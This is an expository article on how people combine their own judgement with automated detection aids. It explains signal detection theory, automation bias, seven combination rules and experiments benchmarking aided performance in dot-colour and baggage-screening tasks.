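# How people use automated aids in detection tasks: automation bias, inefficient strategies and system design

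## Detection tasks, automated aids and the ways they are misused

In a detection task, a person decides whether a target is present, such as a tumour in a scan, a weapon in a suitcase or a fault in a manufactured part. Many people who do this work use an automated aid, which examines the same case and reports whether a target is there, but the person makes the final decision. Since at least the 1980s, psychologists and engineers have studied whether people decide better with an aid than without one, and how close the person and the aid together come to the accuracy that their separate abilities would allow.

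Airport baggage screening is a typical case. A screener looks at an X-ray image of a cabin bag and either clears it or sends it to a colleague, who opens the bag or tests it for traces of explosive. At some airports, software also analyses the image and draws a red frame around any area that might contain explosive material. The screener must then judge whether the frame marks a bomb or something harmless. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, report that state-of-the-art machines flag 75 to 90% of bombs and raise an alarm on 6 to 20% of bags that contain none. To study how screeners cope with such errors, they built a simulation of the software and tested it with 112 professional screeners, who each judged 534 images.

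### Signal detection theory

Every image in that experiment either held a bomb or did not, and the software either raised an alarm or did not. That gives four possible outcomes, with these counts for the software alone:

| | Bomb in the bag (64 images) | No bomb in the bag (470 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 48 hits | 32 false alarms |
| No alarm | 16 misses | 438 correct rejections |

The hit rate is 48 out of 64, or 75%. The false alarm rate is 32 out of 470, or about 7%. Some of the 470 bags held a gun or a knife, but the software checks only for explosives. The 48 hits and 438 correct rejections add up to 486 right answers out of 534, a reliability of 91%.

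Instructions to users most often describe an aid by its reliability, the share of cases on which it is correct. This figure can make a poor aid look good. Software that never raised an alarm would have been right on 470 of the 534 images, or 88%, without finding a single bomb. The hit rate doesn't count false alarms, so software that raised an alarm on every bag would score 100%. Researchers therefore use signal detection theory, a framework from the 1940s, to measure separately how well a detector can tell targets from non-targets and how readily it answers "yes".

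The theory assumes that a single number can express how much evidence each case gives for a target. Bags with bombs give more evidence on average than bags without, but the two distributions overlap, so some harmless bags look more suspicious than some dangerous ones. The detector, whether person or machine, applies a cutoff and answers "target present" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Because of the overlap, no cutoff sorts the bags perfectly. Lowering it catches more bombs but also produces more false alarms.

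Two numbers describe a detector of this kind:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the averages of the two evidence distributions. A d' of 0 means the detector is guessing, and a d' of 5 means it is nearly perfect. The cutoff, c, is the position of the yes-no boundary relative to the midpoint between the two averages. If c is 0, the detector leans neither way. A positive c means it requires more evidence and leans towards "no", and a negative c means it leans towards "yes". Many papers call c the criterion or a measure of response bias.

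For the simulated baggage software, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.07) is −1.48, so d' is about 2.15 and c is about 0.4. The software separates bombs from other contents fairly well and is somewhat biased towards "no".

A machine that finds more bombs is not necessarily better at distinguishing them from harmless objects. Within the ranges for real machines, one with 75% hits and 6% false alarms has a d' of 2.2, and one with 90% hits and 20% false alarms has a d' of 2.1. The second finds more bombs because its designers have set a lower cutoff (c of about −0.2 instead of 0.4). According to Huegli and colleagues, designers usually prefer a low cutoff because they want to miss fewer targets.

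These formulas are based on the assumption that both evidence distributions are normal and equally wide. Otherwise, d' changes somewhat with the cutoff, which makes comparisons between detectors with very different cutoffs less reliable.

### The aid as a second detector

An automated aid, like a person, has a sensitivity and a cutoff. For *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) built an aid for which both were known exactly. Volunteers looked at squares filled with orange and blue dots and decided which colour was more common. The mix was always 52 to 48, in favour of one colour or the other, and orange counted as the target. On each trial, the computer drew a random number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1.5 if the image was mostly orange or −1.5 if it was mostly blue. The aid reported "orange"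 if the number was above zero and "blue" if it was below.

The two averages lie 3 standard deviations apart, so the aid's d' is 3, and a boundary at zero makes it unbiased. It errs only when a draw lands more than 1.5 standard deviations from its average in the wrong direction. This happens about 7% of the time, so the aid is right on 93% of trials. Working alone, the volunteers had a hit rate of 82% and a false alarm rate of 14%, which corresponds to a d' of about 2, decent but lower than the aid's.

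Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, treat the person and the aid as two detectors in sequence. The aid gives its answer first, and the person then decides using that answer and whatever they can see independently. How well the pair performs depends on five quantities: the sensitivity of each, the cutoff of each, and the correlation between the information available to them. The aid adds little if it makes mistakes on the same cases as the person. Even an aid that is a weaker detector than its user can therefore help, provided that its mistakes fall on different cases and the user gives its answers the right weight.

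### Prevalence and predictive value

A person using a 93% reliable aid may conclude that an alarm has a 93% chance of being true. For an unbiased aid, this is correct only when half of all cases contain a target. In most real detection work, the share of cases with a target (the prevalence) is far lower.

Suppose that 10,000 bags pass through a checkpoint and 1% of them, 100 bags, hold a target. The unbiased aid with a d' of 3 flags 93 of those 100 bags. It also flags 6.7% of the other 9,900, which makes about 660 false alarms. Only about 12% of its roughly 753 alarms are therefore correct, a share called the aid's positive predictive value. Its "no" answers are almost always right, since only 7 of more than 9,200 are misses. The aid errs at the same rate on targets and non-targets, and its alarms are much less reliable than its "no" answers only because targets are rare.

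In the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, 12% of the images contained bombs, and 48 of the software's 80 alarms (60%) were correct. If the same software screened bags of which one in 100,000 held a bomb, roughly one alarm in 9,000 would be correct.

Designers can raise the predictive value by raising the cutoff, at the price of more misses. Meyer and Kuchar give the standard result for where the cutoff should lie. In terms of c, with p for the prevalence, it is:

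best c = ln[ ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ] / d'

Each cost here is the extra harm an error does compared with the correct answer. At a prevalence of 1%, a d' of 3 and equal costs, the best cutoff is 1.53. The aid would then raise only about 61 alarms on the 10,000 bags, of which 49 would be true, a predictive value of 80%, but it would miss 51 of the 100 targets. The unbiased cutoff, with its 660 false alarms, is the right choice if a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. Many people would accept that ratio or a higher one for bombs, so a sensibly set aid can still produce many false alarms.

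The calculation leaves out the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have had many false alarms begin to ignore the true ones as well. A cutoff that is best for the aid alone may therefore be a poor one for the aid and its user together.

### What an aid shows, and what the person has to do

The output of an aid on one trial is its cue. A binary cue is a yes or no, while a graded cue adds a rating of strength. In one version of the dot experiment, the screen showed messages such as "Aid judges: Orange 2.14". With Bartlett and McCarley's aid, a reading of 2.14 favours orange by about 600 to 1, while a reading of 0.1 favours it by only about 4 to 3. A binary cue reduces both readings to "orange", which on average favours orange by 14 to 1. Unlike a user with a binary cue, one who can interpret the ratings knows when to rely on the aid and when to look harder.

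A location cue, such as the red frame on the X-ray image, marks where the target may be. How useful it is depends on the task. In the dot experiment, people make a single judgement about one display. The whole square is relevant and in plain view, so the only difficulty is weighing what they see. Baggage screeners have to search the image and find the knife before they can judge it. They can miss it by never looking at the right spot, or by looking at it and mistaking the knife for something else. A d' calculated from search results does not distinguish between these two failures.

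In a search, a location cue can both draw the eye to the right area and add evidence that the object there is a target. Meyer and Kuchar describe an experiment in which people looked for a slightly longer line among 16 lines arranged in four groups. People benefited from a cue to the group that might contain the longer line, but not from a cue that there might be one somewhere on the screen.

An aid that directs attention can also make people miss targets. In a miscue, the aid marks a harmless area while the real target lies elsewhere in the image. The screeners tested by Huegli and colleagues missed more knives when the software had framed some other part of the bag. A binary text message could not have misled them in this way, because it doesn't indicate a location.

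Even when an aid's cue gives no location, results from single judgements may not apply to searches. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022) had people look for knives in coloured X-ray images with a 93% reliable aid that gave its diagnosis as text. Participants performed far below the best possible level, and well below the level found in earlier experiments with an abstract task.

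### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

The usual terms for poor use of aids come from a 1997 review of automation in general by Parasuraman and Riley. They defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions, and disuse as neglect or underuse of automation. For detection aids, disuse has a more exact meaning, which is giving the aid less weight than its accuracy warrants. This includes a screener who gives some weight to a very good aid, but too little, as well as one who switches it off. Parasuraman and Riley attributed much disuse to false alarms, which they traced to designers who had set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering how common the condition was.

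The term automation bias comes from 1990s work by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, mostly on aviation tasks. It is the tendency to accept an aid's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation*, a final report on this research for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two resulting errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite contradictory information. The idea is now applied well beyond aviation. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, citing an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort.

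Research on automation bias suggests that people trust automated aids too much, but studies of how people weigh cues mostly suggest that they trust them too little. Meyer and Kuchar review several of these cue studies and find that people become more willing to answer "yes" after an alarm and less willing without one, but usually by less than the aid's accuracy justifies. They note one exception, where people gave extra weight to a highly accurate cue and paid less attention to their own evidence, although their own evidence was better. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) for the US Army Research Laboratory, states that operators often both underuse aids and rely on them too heavily.

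The two tendencies can appear in the same people. In one of the NASA experiments, students flew a simplified flight simulation with an aid whose instructions were correct 94% of the time. They underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82%. Yet they followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though gauges and a map that they knew to be accurate contradicted them.

Some of the conflict may arise because researchers count different cases. Research on automation bias concentrates on cases the aid gets wrong, where agreeing with it is always an error, while research on cue weighting covers all cases, most of which a good aid gets right. Someone who follows a good aid less often than is optimal will still accept some of its wrong answers.

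## Rules for combining a person's judgement with an aid's

To judge whether someone gives an aid too much or too little weight, researchers need to know what the right weight would be. They define a rule for combining the person's judgement and the aid's into a single answer, then calculate how well a pair that followed it would perform. Bartlett and McCarley compared the performance predicted by seven such rules with the results of their dot experiments. Some of the rules are good policies, while others waste much of the available information and are of interest mainly as guesses at what people do.

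To compare the rules, suppose a person has a d' of 2 and an aid has a d' of 3, roughly the values in those experiments. Neither leans towards "yes" or "no", half the trials contain a target, a miss does as much harm as a false alarm, and the two make their mistakes independently. Alone, the person is right on 84.1% of trials and the aid on 93.3%. Over 1,000 trials, both are right on 785, only the aid is right on 148, only the person is right on 56, and both are wrong on 11.

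### Rules that use only the two answers

Suppose the person decides alone and then compares answers with the aid. The two disagree on 204 of the 1,000 trials, and the simplest rules are ways of settling those disagreements.

Under the coin flip rule, the person picks one of the two answers at random. Bahrami and colleagues considered this rule in 2010 for pairs of people who make a decision together. It requires no knowledge of how good either member of the pair is. The joint hit rate is the average of the two separate rates:

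joint hit rate = (person's hit rate + aid's hit rate) / 2

The joint false alarm rate is an average in the same way. In the example, the pair has 88.7% hits and 11.3% false alarms, which gives a joint d' of 2.42. This is better than the person alone but worse than the aid alone, as is true of any pair with unequal members. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) point out in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that a pair that breaks ties at random is right exactly as often as the average of its two members.

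Probability matching is also a random rule, but the person sides with the aid as often as the aid is correct. With R for the aid's reliability:

joint hit rate = R × aid's hit rate + (1 − R) × person's hit rate

The false alarm rate has the same form. The name comes from experiments in which people predict random events. If a light is red 70% of the time, many people guess "red" on about 70% of trials and are right 58% of the time. They would be right 70% of the time if they always guessed "red". A person who treats a 93% reliable aid this way adopts its answer in 93% of disagreements and overrules it in the rest, however sure they are of their own answer. The joint d' is 2.91, and the pair is right on 92.7% of trials. To follow this rule, the person needs to know only the aid's reliability, which the instructions usually state.

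The person does slightly better by always siding with whichever of the two is more sensitive. Here, that means adopting the aid's answer every time. With dH for the person's d' and dA for the aid's:

joint d' = the larger of dH and dA

The result is 3.00, or 93.3% correct. The person has to know which of the two is the better detector, and many people may not. In the example, the aid is right in 148 of the 204 disagreements, so no other way of settling them gives more right answers if the person has only the two yes-no answers to go on. But a person who always copies the aid contributes nothing, and the organisation could save that person's salary by using the aid alone.

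A different approach is to answer "target absent" only if both say so. Pollack and Madans analysed this rule in 1964, along with its mirror image, in which both must say "target present". The pair then misses a target only if both miss it, and raises a false alarm if either does:

joint hit rate = 1 − (person's miss rate × aid's miss rate)

joint false alarm rate = 1 − (person's correct rejection rate × aid's correct rejection rate)

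In the example, the pair finds 98.9% of targets but raises false alarms on 21.5% of the other trials. The joint d' is 3.09, higher than the aid's, but the pair is right on only 88.7% of trials, exactly as often as with the coin flip. Accuracy can be this low despite the higher d' because d' does not measure bias, and the pair is strongly biased towards "yes" (c = −0.76). An unbiased detector with the same d' would be right on 93.9% of trials.

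Whether the bias is a fault depends on how harmful misses are relative to false alarms. Compared with the aid alone, the rule prevents 28 misses in 1,000 trials and adds 74 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 2.6 times as harmful as a false alarm. A hospital might well accept that trade-off, but it could get most of the same benefit by lowering the aid's cutoff. An aid with a d' of 3 that raised false alarms on 21.5% of non-target trials would find 98.6% of the targets by itself.

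### Moving the cutoff after each cue

All of these rules ignore how sure the person is about a case. Someone who sees an obvious tumour and someone who sees a doubtful shadow both answer "yes", but the first has much better reason to overrule an aid that says "no". The pair has to use this difference in confidence to pick out the 56 trials on which only the person is right.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed flight decks, power plant control rooms and automated factories as systems in which an automatic monitor alerts a human one. In the same year, Robinson and Sorkin worked out how the person should combine their own judgement with the aid's. In their model, the person sees the aid's output first, then examines the case with a lower cutoff if the output was "yes" and a higher one if it was "no". This is called the contingent cutoff strategy, and how well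 it works depends on how far the person shifts the cutoff.

The calculation for the best shift appears in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), by Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues. It starts with what the person should believe after hearing from the aid but before looking. In the example, a "yes" from the aid means that the chance of a target is 93.3%. The best cutoff, expressed as a ratio of likelihoods, is then:

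β = (1 − 0.933) / 0.933 = 0.072

In other words, the person should overrule the aid only if their own evidence favours "no" by more than 14 to 1. To convert this ratio to the scale of c, the person's evidence scale, one takes the natural logarithm and divides by the person's d':

c after "yes" = ln(0.072) / 2 = −1.32

After a "no" from the aid, the chance of a target is 6.7%, and the same steps give a cutoff of +1.32.

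These cutoffs determine what happens on each kind of trial. Here, Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve back into a proportion, the reverse of z. If there is a target and the aid has found it, the person also says "yes" on Φ(1 + 1.32), or 99.0%, of trials. If the aid has missed the target, the person still says "yes" on Φ(1 − 1.32), or 37.5%. On trials without a target, the person goes along with 62.5% of the aid's false alarms and adds a false alarm of their own on 1.0% of the trials that the aid correctly rejected. The joint rates combine these figures in proportion to how often the aid is right and wrong:

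joint hit rate = 0.933 × 0.990 + 0.067 × 0.375 = 0.949

joint false alarm rate = 0.067 × 0.625 + 0.933 × 0.010 = 0.051

The joint d' is z(0.949) − z(0.051), or 3.27, and the pair is right on 94.9% of trials.

An ideal user makes slightly fewer errors than the aid alone, 51 in 1,000 trials instead of 67. The user corrects about 25 of the aid's errors but overrides 9 or 10 of its right answers. Even this ideal user accepts more than 60% of the aid's wrong answers, so often agreeing with an aid's mistakes does not by itself show automation bias.

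The person also needs to know more than the simpler rules require: the predictive values of the aid's "yes" and "no", their own sensitivity, and how serious each kind of error is. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) gives the general procedure for finding the two cutoffs, which is to replace the prevalence in the ordinary formula for the best cutoff with the probability of a target given the aid's answer.

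If only 1% of cases contain a target and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff without an aid is 2.30. With the aid from the example, it is 0.98 after an alarm and 3.62 after no alarm. After an alarm, the person should be much more willing to say "yes", but should still lean towards "no", because most alarms are false at this prevalence.

The two cutoffs are 2.64 apart, the same distance as at equal odds. Meyer and Kuchar show that this is because prevalence and costs move both of the person's cutoffs by the same amount. The best shift, measured as a difference in ln β, depends only on how good the aid is and where its own cutoff lies. The person's sensitivity matters only when converting the shift to the scale of c, where a less sensitive person has to move further.

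If an aid is biased, an alarm and no alarm should shift the person's cutoff by different amounts. In one of Meyer and Kuchar's examples, the aid and the person both have a d' of 1, and the aid leans towards "yes" with a c of −0.3. An alarm should lower the person's cutoff by 0.63, while no alarm should raise it by 1.01. The shifts differ because an alarm gives less information than no alarm when the aid raises alarms freely.

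### Weighing the strength of both pieces of evidence

The pair can do better still if the aid gives a graded cue. In *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, Sorkin and Dai (1994) used the sensitivities of a group's members to derive the group's best possible performance, and the same mathematics applies to a person and an aid.

The best rule, optimal weighting, is to add up the two pieces of evidence after multiplying each by the sensitivity of its source:

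combined evidence = dH × person's evidence + dA × aid's evidence

Each piece of evidence is measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between targets and non-targets, positive for "yes" and negative for "no". If targets and non-targets are equally likely and the two kinds of error are equally serious, the pair answers "yes" when the weighted sum is above zero. Each piece of evidence is weighted by its source's sensitivity because, for a detector of this kind, sensitivity times evidence equals the logarithm of the odds in favour of a target, and the log odds from independent sources can be added.

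In the example, the weights are 2 and 3. The person's evidence averages +1 on target trials and −1 on others, and the aid's averages +1.5 and −1.5. The sum therefore averages +6.5 or −6.5, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²), or 3.61. Dividing the distance of 13 by 3.61 gives a joint d' of 3.61, and in general:

joint d' = √(dH² + dA²)

The pair is right on 96.4% of trials, compared with 94.9% for the best use of a binary cue.

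The gain comes from trials such as one where the person looks at a dot image and leans towards blue, with evidence of −0.5. If the aid reports "Orange 0.1", the sum is 2 × (−0.5) + 3 × 0.1 = −0.7, so the pair should answer "blue". If the aid reports "Orange 2.14", the sum is about +5.4, so the answer is clearly "orange". A person who saw only the word "orange" would have to treat the two trials alike, and would do best to side with the aid on both.

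Optimal weighting is hard for people. As Bartlett and McCarley explain, their volunteers would have needed to know how their own impressions varied for orange and for blue images, how the aid's readings varied, and how much more sensitive the aid was. They would then have had to calculate a weighted average on every trial. The numbers on the screen weren't self-explanatory, and the volunteers learned only that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be correct.

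Uniform weighting is easier. The person gives both pieces of evidence the same weight, and so does not need to know which source is better. Both still have to be on a common scale. The formula is:

joint d' = (dH + dA) / √2

In the example this gives a d' of 3.54, or 96.1% correct, so using the wrong weights lowers accuracy very little. Bartlett and McCarley therefore doubt that poor weighting explains why their volunteers gained so little from graded cues. Equal weights lower accuracy substantially only if one source is much more sensitive than the other. With an aid whose d' is 3, the pair does worse than the aid alone once the person's d' is less than about 1.24, because the person's evidence then adds more noise than information.

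The following table lists the seven rules for the example, from the highest joint d' to the lowest.

| Rule | Evidence it uses | What the person must know | Joint d' | Trials correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Strength of both | How both kinds of evidence vary, and both sensitivities | 3.61 | 96.4% |
| Uniform weighting | Strength of both | A common scale for the two | 3.54 | 96.1% |
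| Optimal contingent cutoff | Strength of the person's, yes or no from the aid | Predictive value of each cue, own sensitivity, costs | 3.27 | 94.9% |
| "Absent" only if both say so | Yes or no from both | Nothing | 3.09 | 88.7% |
| Better detector decides | Yes or no from one | Which is more sensitive | 3.00 | 93.3% |
| Probability matching | Yes or no from both | The aid's reliability | 2.91 | 92.7% |
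| Coin flip | Yes or no from both | Nothing | 2.42 | 88.7% |

In experiments, people usually perform near the bottom of this range. But a person whose d' matches a rule's is not necessarily following that rule, since quite different strategies can produce the same d'.

### How much a pair can gain, and how much trust it takes

The contingent cutoff has no formula as short as the square root for optimal weighting. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best joint d' for many combinations of person and binary aid, also varying the aid's cutoff to find the most favourable setting. They then fitted an approximation:

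joint d' ≈ √(dH² + dA² − 0.3 × dH × dA)

The last term represents the information lost when the aid reduces its evidence to a yes or no. For the example, the approximation gives 3.35, slightly above the exact 3.27 for an unbiased aid. The approximation fails when one member of the pair is less than 30% as sensitive as the other. It then gives a joint d' below that of the better member, even though an ideal user could at least match the better member by ignoring the other.

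Pairing helps most when the person and the aid are about equally sensitive. If both have a d' of 1, the best joint d' is about 1.3. If the aid's d' is 2 and the person's is 1, the best joint d' is only about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. A less sensitive aid likewise adds little to the person's performance. If the person's d' is 1 and the aid's is 0.5, the best joint d' is about 1.08.

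These are upper limits, which a person reaches only by shifting the cutoff by the right amount. Meyer and Kuchar also calculated the effect of trusting an aid too little or too much. They measured trust as the person's actual shift between the two cutoffs divided by the best shift. At a ratio of 0 the person ignores the aid, at 1 the person uses it perfectly, and at very high values the person simply copies it. The table uses their method to show the percentage of trials on which the pair is right when a person with a d' of 2 works with either the aid from the example or a much weaker one.

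| Size of the person's shift | Aid with a d' of 3 | Aid with a d' of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ignores the aid) | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Half the best shift | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| The best shift | 94.9% | 86.0% |
| Twice the best shift | 93.6% | 84.5% |
| Three times the best shift | 93.3% | 81.1% |
| Copies the aid | 93.3% | 69.1% |

With the strong aid, a person who shifts by half the best amount scores much higher than they would unaided, and may well feel that they are using the aid sensibly. But the pair does slightly worse than the aid would alone, and the person needs to make at least 54% of the best shift to beat it. Trusting the strong aid too much does far less harm than trusting it too little, because the worst result is the aid's own 93.3%.

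With the weak aid, the greater risk is trusting it too much. A person who trusts it too little loses at most the two percentage points it could have added, while a person who shifts by more than about twice the right amount would do better without it. In general, giving too much weight to the weaker member of the pair does more harm than giving it too little. People tend to make this more harmful error. Participants in the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review gave too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones.

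Misplaced trust does less damage when the person and the aid are about equally good. A person who drifts towards ignoring the aid or copying it then mostly just loses the benefit of combining the two judgements. Meyer and Kuchar therefore think pairs of very unequal detectors need the most care, since there is little to gain from combining their judgements and much to lose from misplaced trust.

### Two measures of efficiency

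Efficiency is how close aided performance comes to the best possible. One measure of it is the best possible d' minus the observed d'. Bartlett and McCarley report their results this way for each of the seven rules. If the pair in the example achieved a joint d' of 3.00, it would fall 0.61 short of optimal weighting.

The other common measure is a squared ratio:

efficiency = (observed joint d' / best possible joint d')²

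d' is squared because independent sources of evidence add up in d'², as the formula for optimal weighting shows. The person contributes 4 and the aid 9, for a total of 13. A pair that achieves a d' of 3.00 has used 9 of the 13, an efficiency of 69%, and has in effect discarded the person's evidence. A person who ignored the aid would have an efficiency of 4/13, or 31%.

Both measures depend on which rule is taken as the best. When the aid gives only a binary cue, a person can't weight its evidence optimally, because the cue doesn't show how strong that evidence is. The fair standard is then the optimal contingent cutoff, and against it the same joint d' of 3.00 has a shortfall of only 0.27 and an efficiency of 84%. Experiments can be compared on these measures only if they use the same standard.

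A high efficiency score may also reflect a bad aid. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), Bartlett's doctoral thesis, compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. People performed better with the two more reliable aids, but came closer to the best possible level as reliability fell. The thesis's explanation is that the best strategy with a useless aid is to ignore it. According to the formulas, an unbiased aid that is right 60% of the time has a d' of only 0.5, so a person with a d' of 2 who ignored it would still have an efficiency of 94% against optimal weighting. If the same person ignored a 96% reliable aid, their efficiency would be 25%.

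The difference measure needs similar care, because a given shortfall in d' lowers accuracy more at some levels of d' than at others. For an unbiased detector, a drop from 2.5 to 2.0 lowers accuracy from 89% to 84%, while a drop from 3.6 to 3.1 lowers it from 96% to 94%.

### Assumptions, and what happens when errors overlap

Meyer and Kuchar list the assumptions behind their calculations, most of which do not always hold in real work. They assume that the person wants what the organisation wants. A screener whom supervisors blame for long queues may want to avoid false alarms more than the airport does, and would then choose a cutoff that looks wrong by the airport's standard. Meyer and Kuchar also assume that events are independent over time, but a machine that has just produced one faulty part is more likely to produce another.

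The assumption of normal distributions also matters, and the distributions must stay the same whether or not the aid raises an alarm. Meyer and Kuchar cite an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto which suggests that they may change, possibly because people look more carefully after an alarm. A person's d' without an aid would then be a poor guide to their d' with one. Even if the person's and the aid's distributions are both normal, combining a graded judgement with a yes-no cue does not produce normal distributions for the pair, so the joint d' depends somewhat on where the cutoffs lie.

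The assumption most likely to distort the results is that the person and the aid err independently. Among cases that contain a target, this means the aid is no more likely to miss the ones the person misses than the ones the person detects, and the same applies to false alarms on the other cases. Two good detectors can err independently and still agree on most cases, because both are usually right. The assumption held by design in the dot experiments, because the aid never analysed the image. It may fail when an aid analyses the same X-ray as its user, since a small, faint tumour behind a rib could be hard for both to detect.

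For graded evidence with a correlation of r between the two sources, within targets and within non-targets, the best joint d' is:

joint d' = √[(dH² + dA² − 2 × r × dH × dA) / (1 − r²)]

With r at 0, this is the formula for optimal weighting. In the example, a correlation of 0.25 lowers the best joint d' from 3.61 to 3.27, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 3.06. At two-thirds it is exactly 3.00, and the person adds nothing to the aid. (At still higher correlations the formula rises again, but only for someone who could use their own impression to subtract the error they share with the aid, which no real user is likely to do.)

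Overlapping errors also affect the rule of answering "absent" only when the person and the aid both do. If their errors are independent, the pair misses about 1% of targets. If the person also misses every target that the aid misses, the pair misses 6.7%, as many as the aid alone. Overlap doesn't affect the coin flip, probability matching or letting the better detector decide, because under those rules the person takes the final answer on each trial from one member of the pair, chosen without regard to the evidence.

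Guo and colleagues make the stronger claim that once the correlation between two detectors' errors passes a threshold, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better detector. For two equally good detectors with accuracy near chance, they put the threshold at roughly that accuracy. They give the example of two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time and whose errors correlate at 0.80, and say that combining their judgements probably cannot improve on their individual performance.

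Guo and colleagues' threshold is hard to reconcile with the normal model on which they build. When two detectors have the same d', the formula above simplifies to d' × √(2 / (1 + r)), which is larger than d' for any correlation r below 1. The two radiologists would still improve slightly, from 75.0% to about 75.3%. Guo and colleagues' formula for the threshold, which they call exact only near chance, gives a correlation of 3.2 for two detectors that are each right 80% of the time, but no correlation can exceed 1. It is sounder to conclude that overlap gradually shrinks the possible gain until it is too small to be worth having.

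Overlap can also make people look worse at using aids than they are. Suppose the two sources in the example correlate at 0.5, but a researcher doesn't know this and takes 3.61 as the best possible joint d'. A person who used the aid perfectly would reach 3.06, and the researcher would report an efficiency of 72%.

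## How far aided performance falls short of the best possible

To measure the shortfall, researchers have each participant do the same task with and without an aid. The unaided trials give the person's own d'. Researchers usually simulate the aid and set its accuracy, so they already know its d'. They put both numbers into the formula for each rule, which predicts the joint d' the person would reach by following that rule. They then subtract the d' the person actually achieved with the aid from each prediction. A positive difference means the person did worse than the rule predicts.

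This method, known as benchmarking, allows for differences in ability. Someone with a d' of 1 has more to gain from a good aid than someone with a d' of 3, so the researchers make separate predictions for each person and average the differences afterwards. The method assumes that people see equally well with and without the aid. If they look less carefully because they have an aid, the resulting drop in performance looks like poor use of the aid.

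### The dot experiments

The three dot experiments that Bartlett and McCarley published in 2017 show in detail how benchmarking works. The researchers recruited 113 adults at Flinders University in Australia and asked them to imagine they were geologists sorting samples of a fictional mineral into an orange and a blue strain. The instructions described the aid as a chemical test that was right 93% of the time, so the volunteers had good reason to think it used information they couldn't see. They could disagree with it at any time.

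After 50 practice trials without the aid and 50 with it, each volunteer did 100 trials of each kind. Some began with the aided trials and others with the unaided ones, so that practice would not favour either. On aided trials, the aid's answer appeared for one second before the image. The image stayed on the screen until the volunteer responded, and a message then showed whether the response was correct.

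In the first of the three experiments, 40 volunteers saw the colour that the aid had chosen and a rating of how strong the aid's evidence was. In the second, 37 volunteers saw only the colour. In the third, 36 volunteers saw both, and they won five points for each right answer and lost five for each wrong one.

The aid helped in all three, raising accuracy from about 84% to about 90% and d' by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58. The average gain in d' across the pooled data was 0.54. Given the data and the assumptions of the analysis, there is a 95% chance that the true average lies between 0.40 and 0.67. The table shows how much higher d' would have been under each rule. A minus sign means that people did better than the rule.

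| Rule | Ratings | No ratings | Ratings and points | All three (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) |
| Uniform weighting | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Optimal contingent cutoff | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 (0.57 to 0.80) |
| "Absent" only if both say so | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.57) |
| Better detector decides | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 (0.17 to 0.41) |
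| Probability matching | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.22) |
| Coin flip | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.27 (−0.38 to −0.16) |

The aid raised the volunteers' average d' by 0.54, to about 2.7. The best possible use of the aid would have raised it by another 1.00, to about 3.7, so they got about a third of the possible benefit. Their efficiency was 53%. In the second experiment, the aid gave no ratings, so the fair standard is the optimal contingent cutoff. By that standard, the volunteers gained 0.55 and missed another 0.65, so they got less than half of the possible benefit.

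The volunteers also did worse than the aid alone. They made about ten errors in 100 trials, whereas someone who always followed the aid's recommendation, without looking at the images, would have made about seven.

Bartlett and McCarley left out five volunteers whose unaided d' was below 0.5, because they had probably misunderstood the task or not followed the instructions. Including them did not change the pattern.

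Neither the ratings nor the points made a credible difference. People with ratings gained slightly less from the aid than people without them, a difference of −0.07 with an interval from −0.41 to 0.27. The points were associated with an extra gain of 0.10, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.47. Either could therefore still have a moderate benefit. But people who had ratings still fell about 1.00 short of optimal weighting, which rules out anything close to the full benefit of the ratings.

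Of the seven rules, probability matching came closest to the observed d'. Other features of the data show that the volunteers were not following it, but Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could still use it to forecast performance. A designer who knows the d' of the future users and of the planned aid can estimate how well they will perform together and decide whether the aid is worth its price.

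### Baggage, faces and human partners

In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, people looking for knives performed most like the coin flip rule, the least efficient of the rules tested. A forecast based on probability matching would therefore have overestimated their performance. For a person with a d' of 2 and an aid with a d' of 3, the coin flip rule produces four more errors per 100 trials than probability matching.

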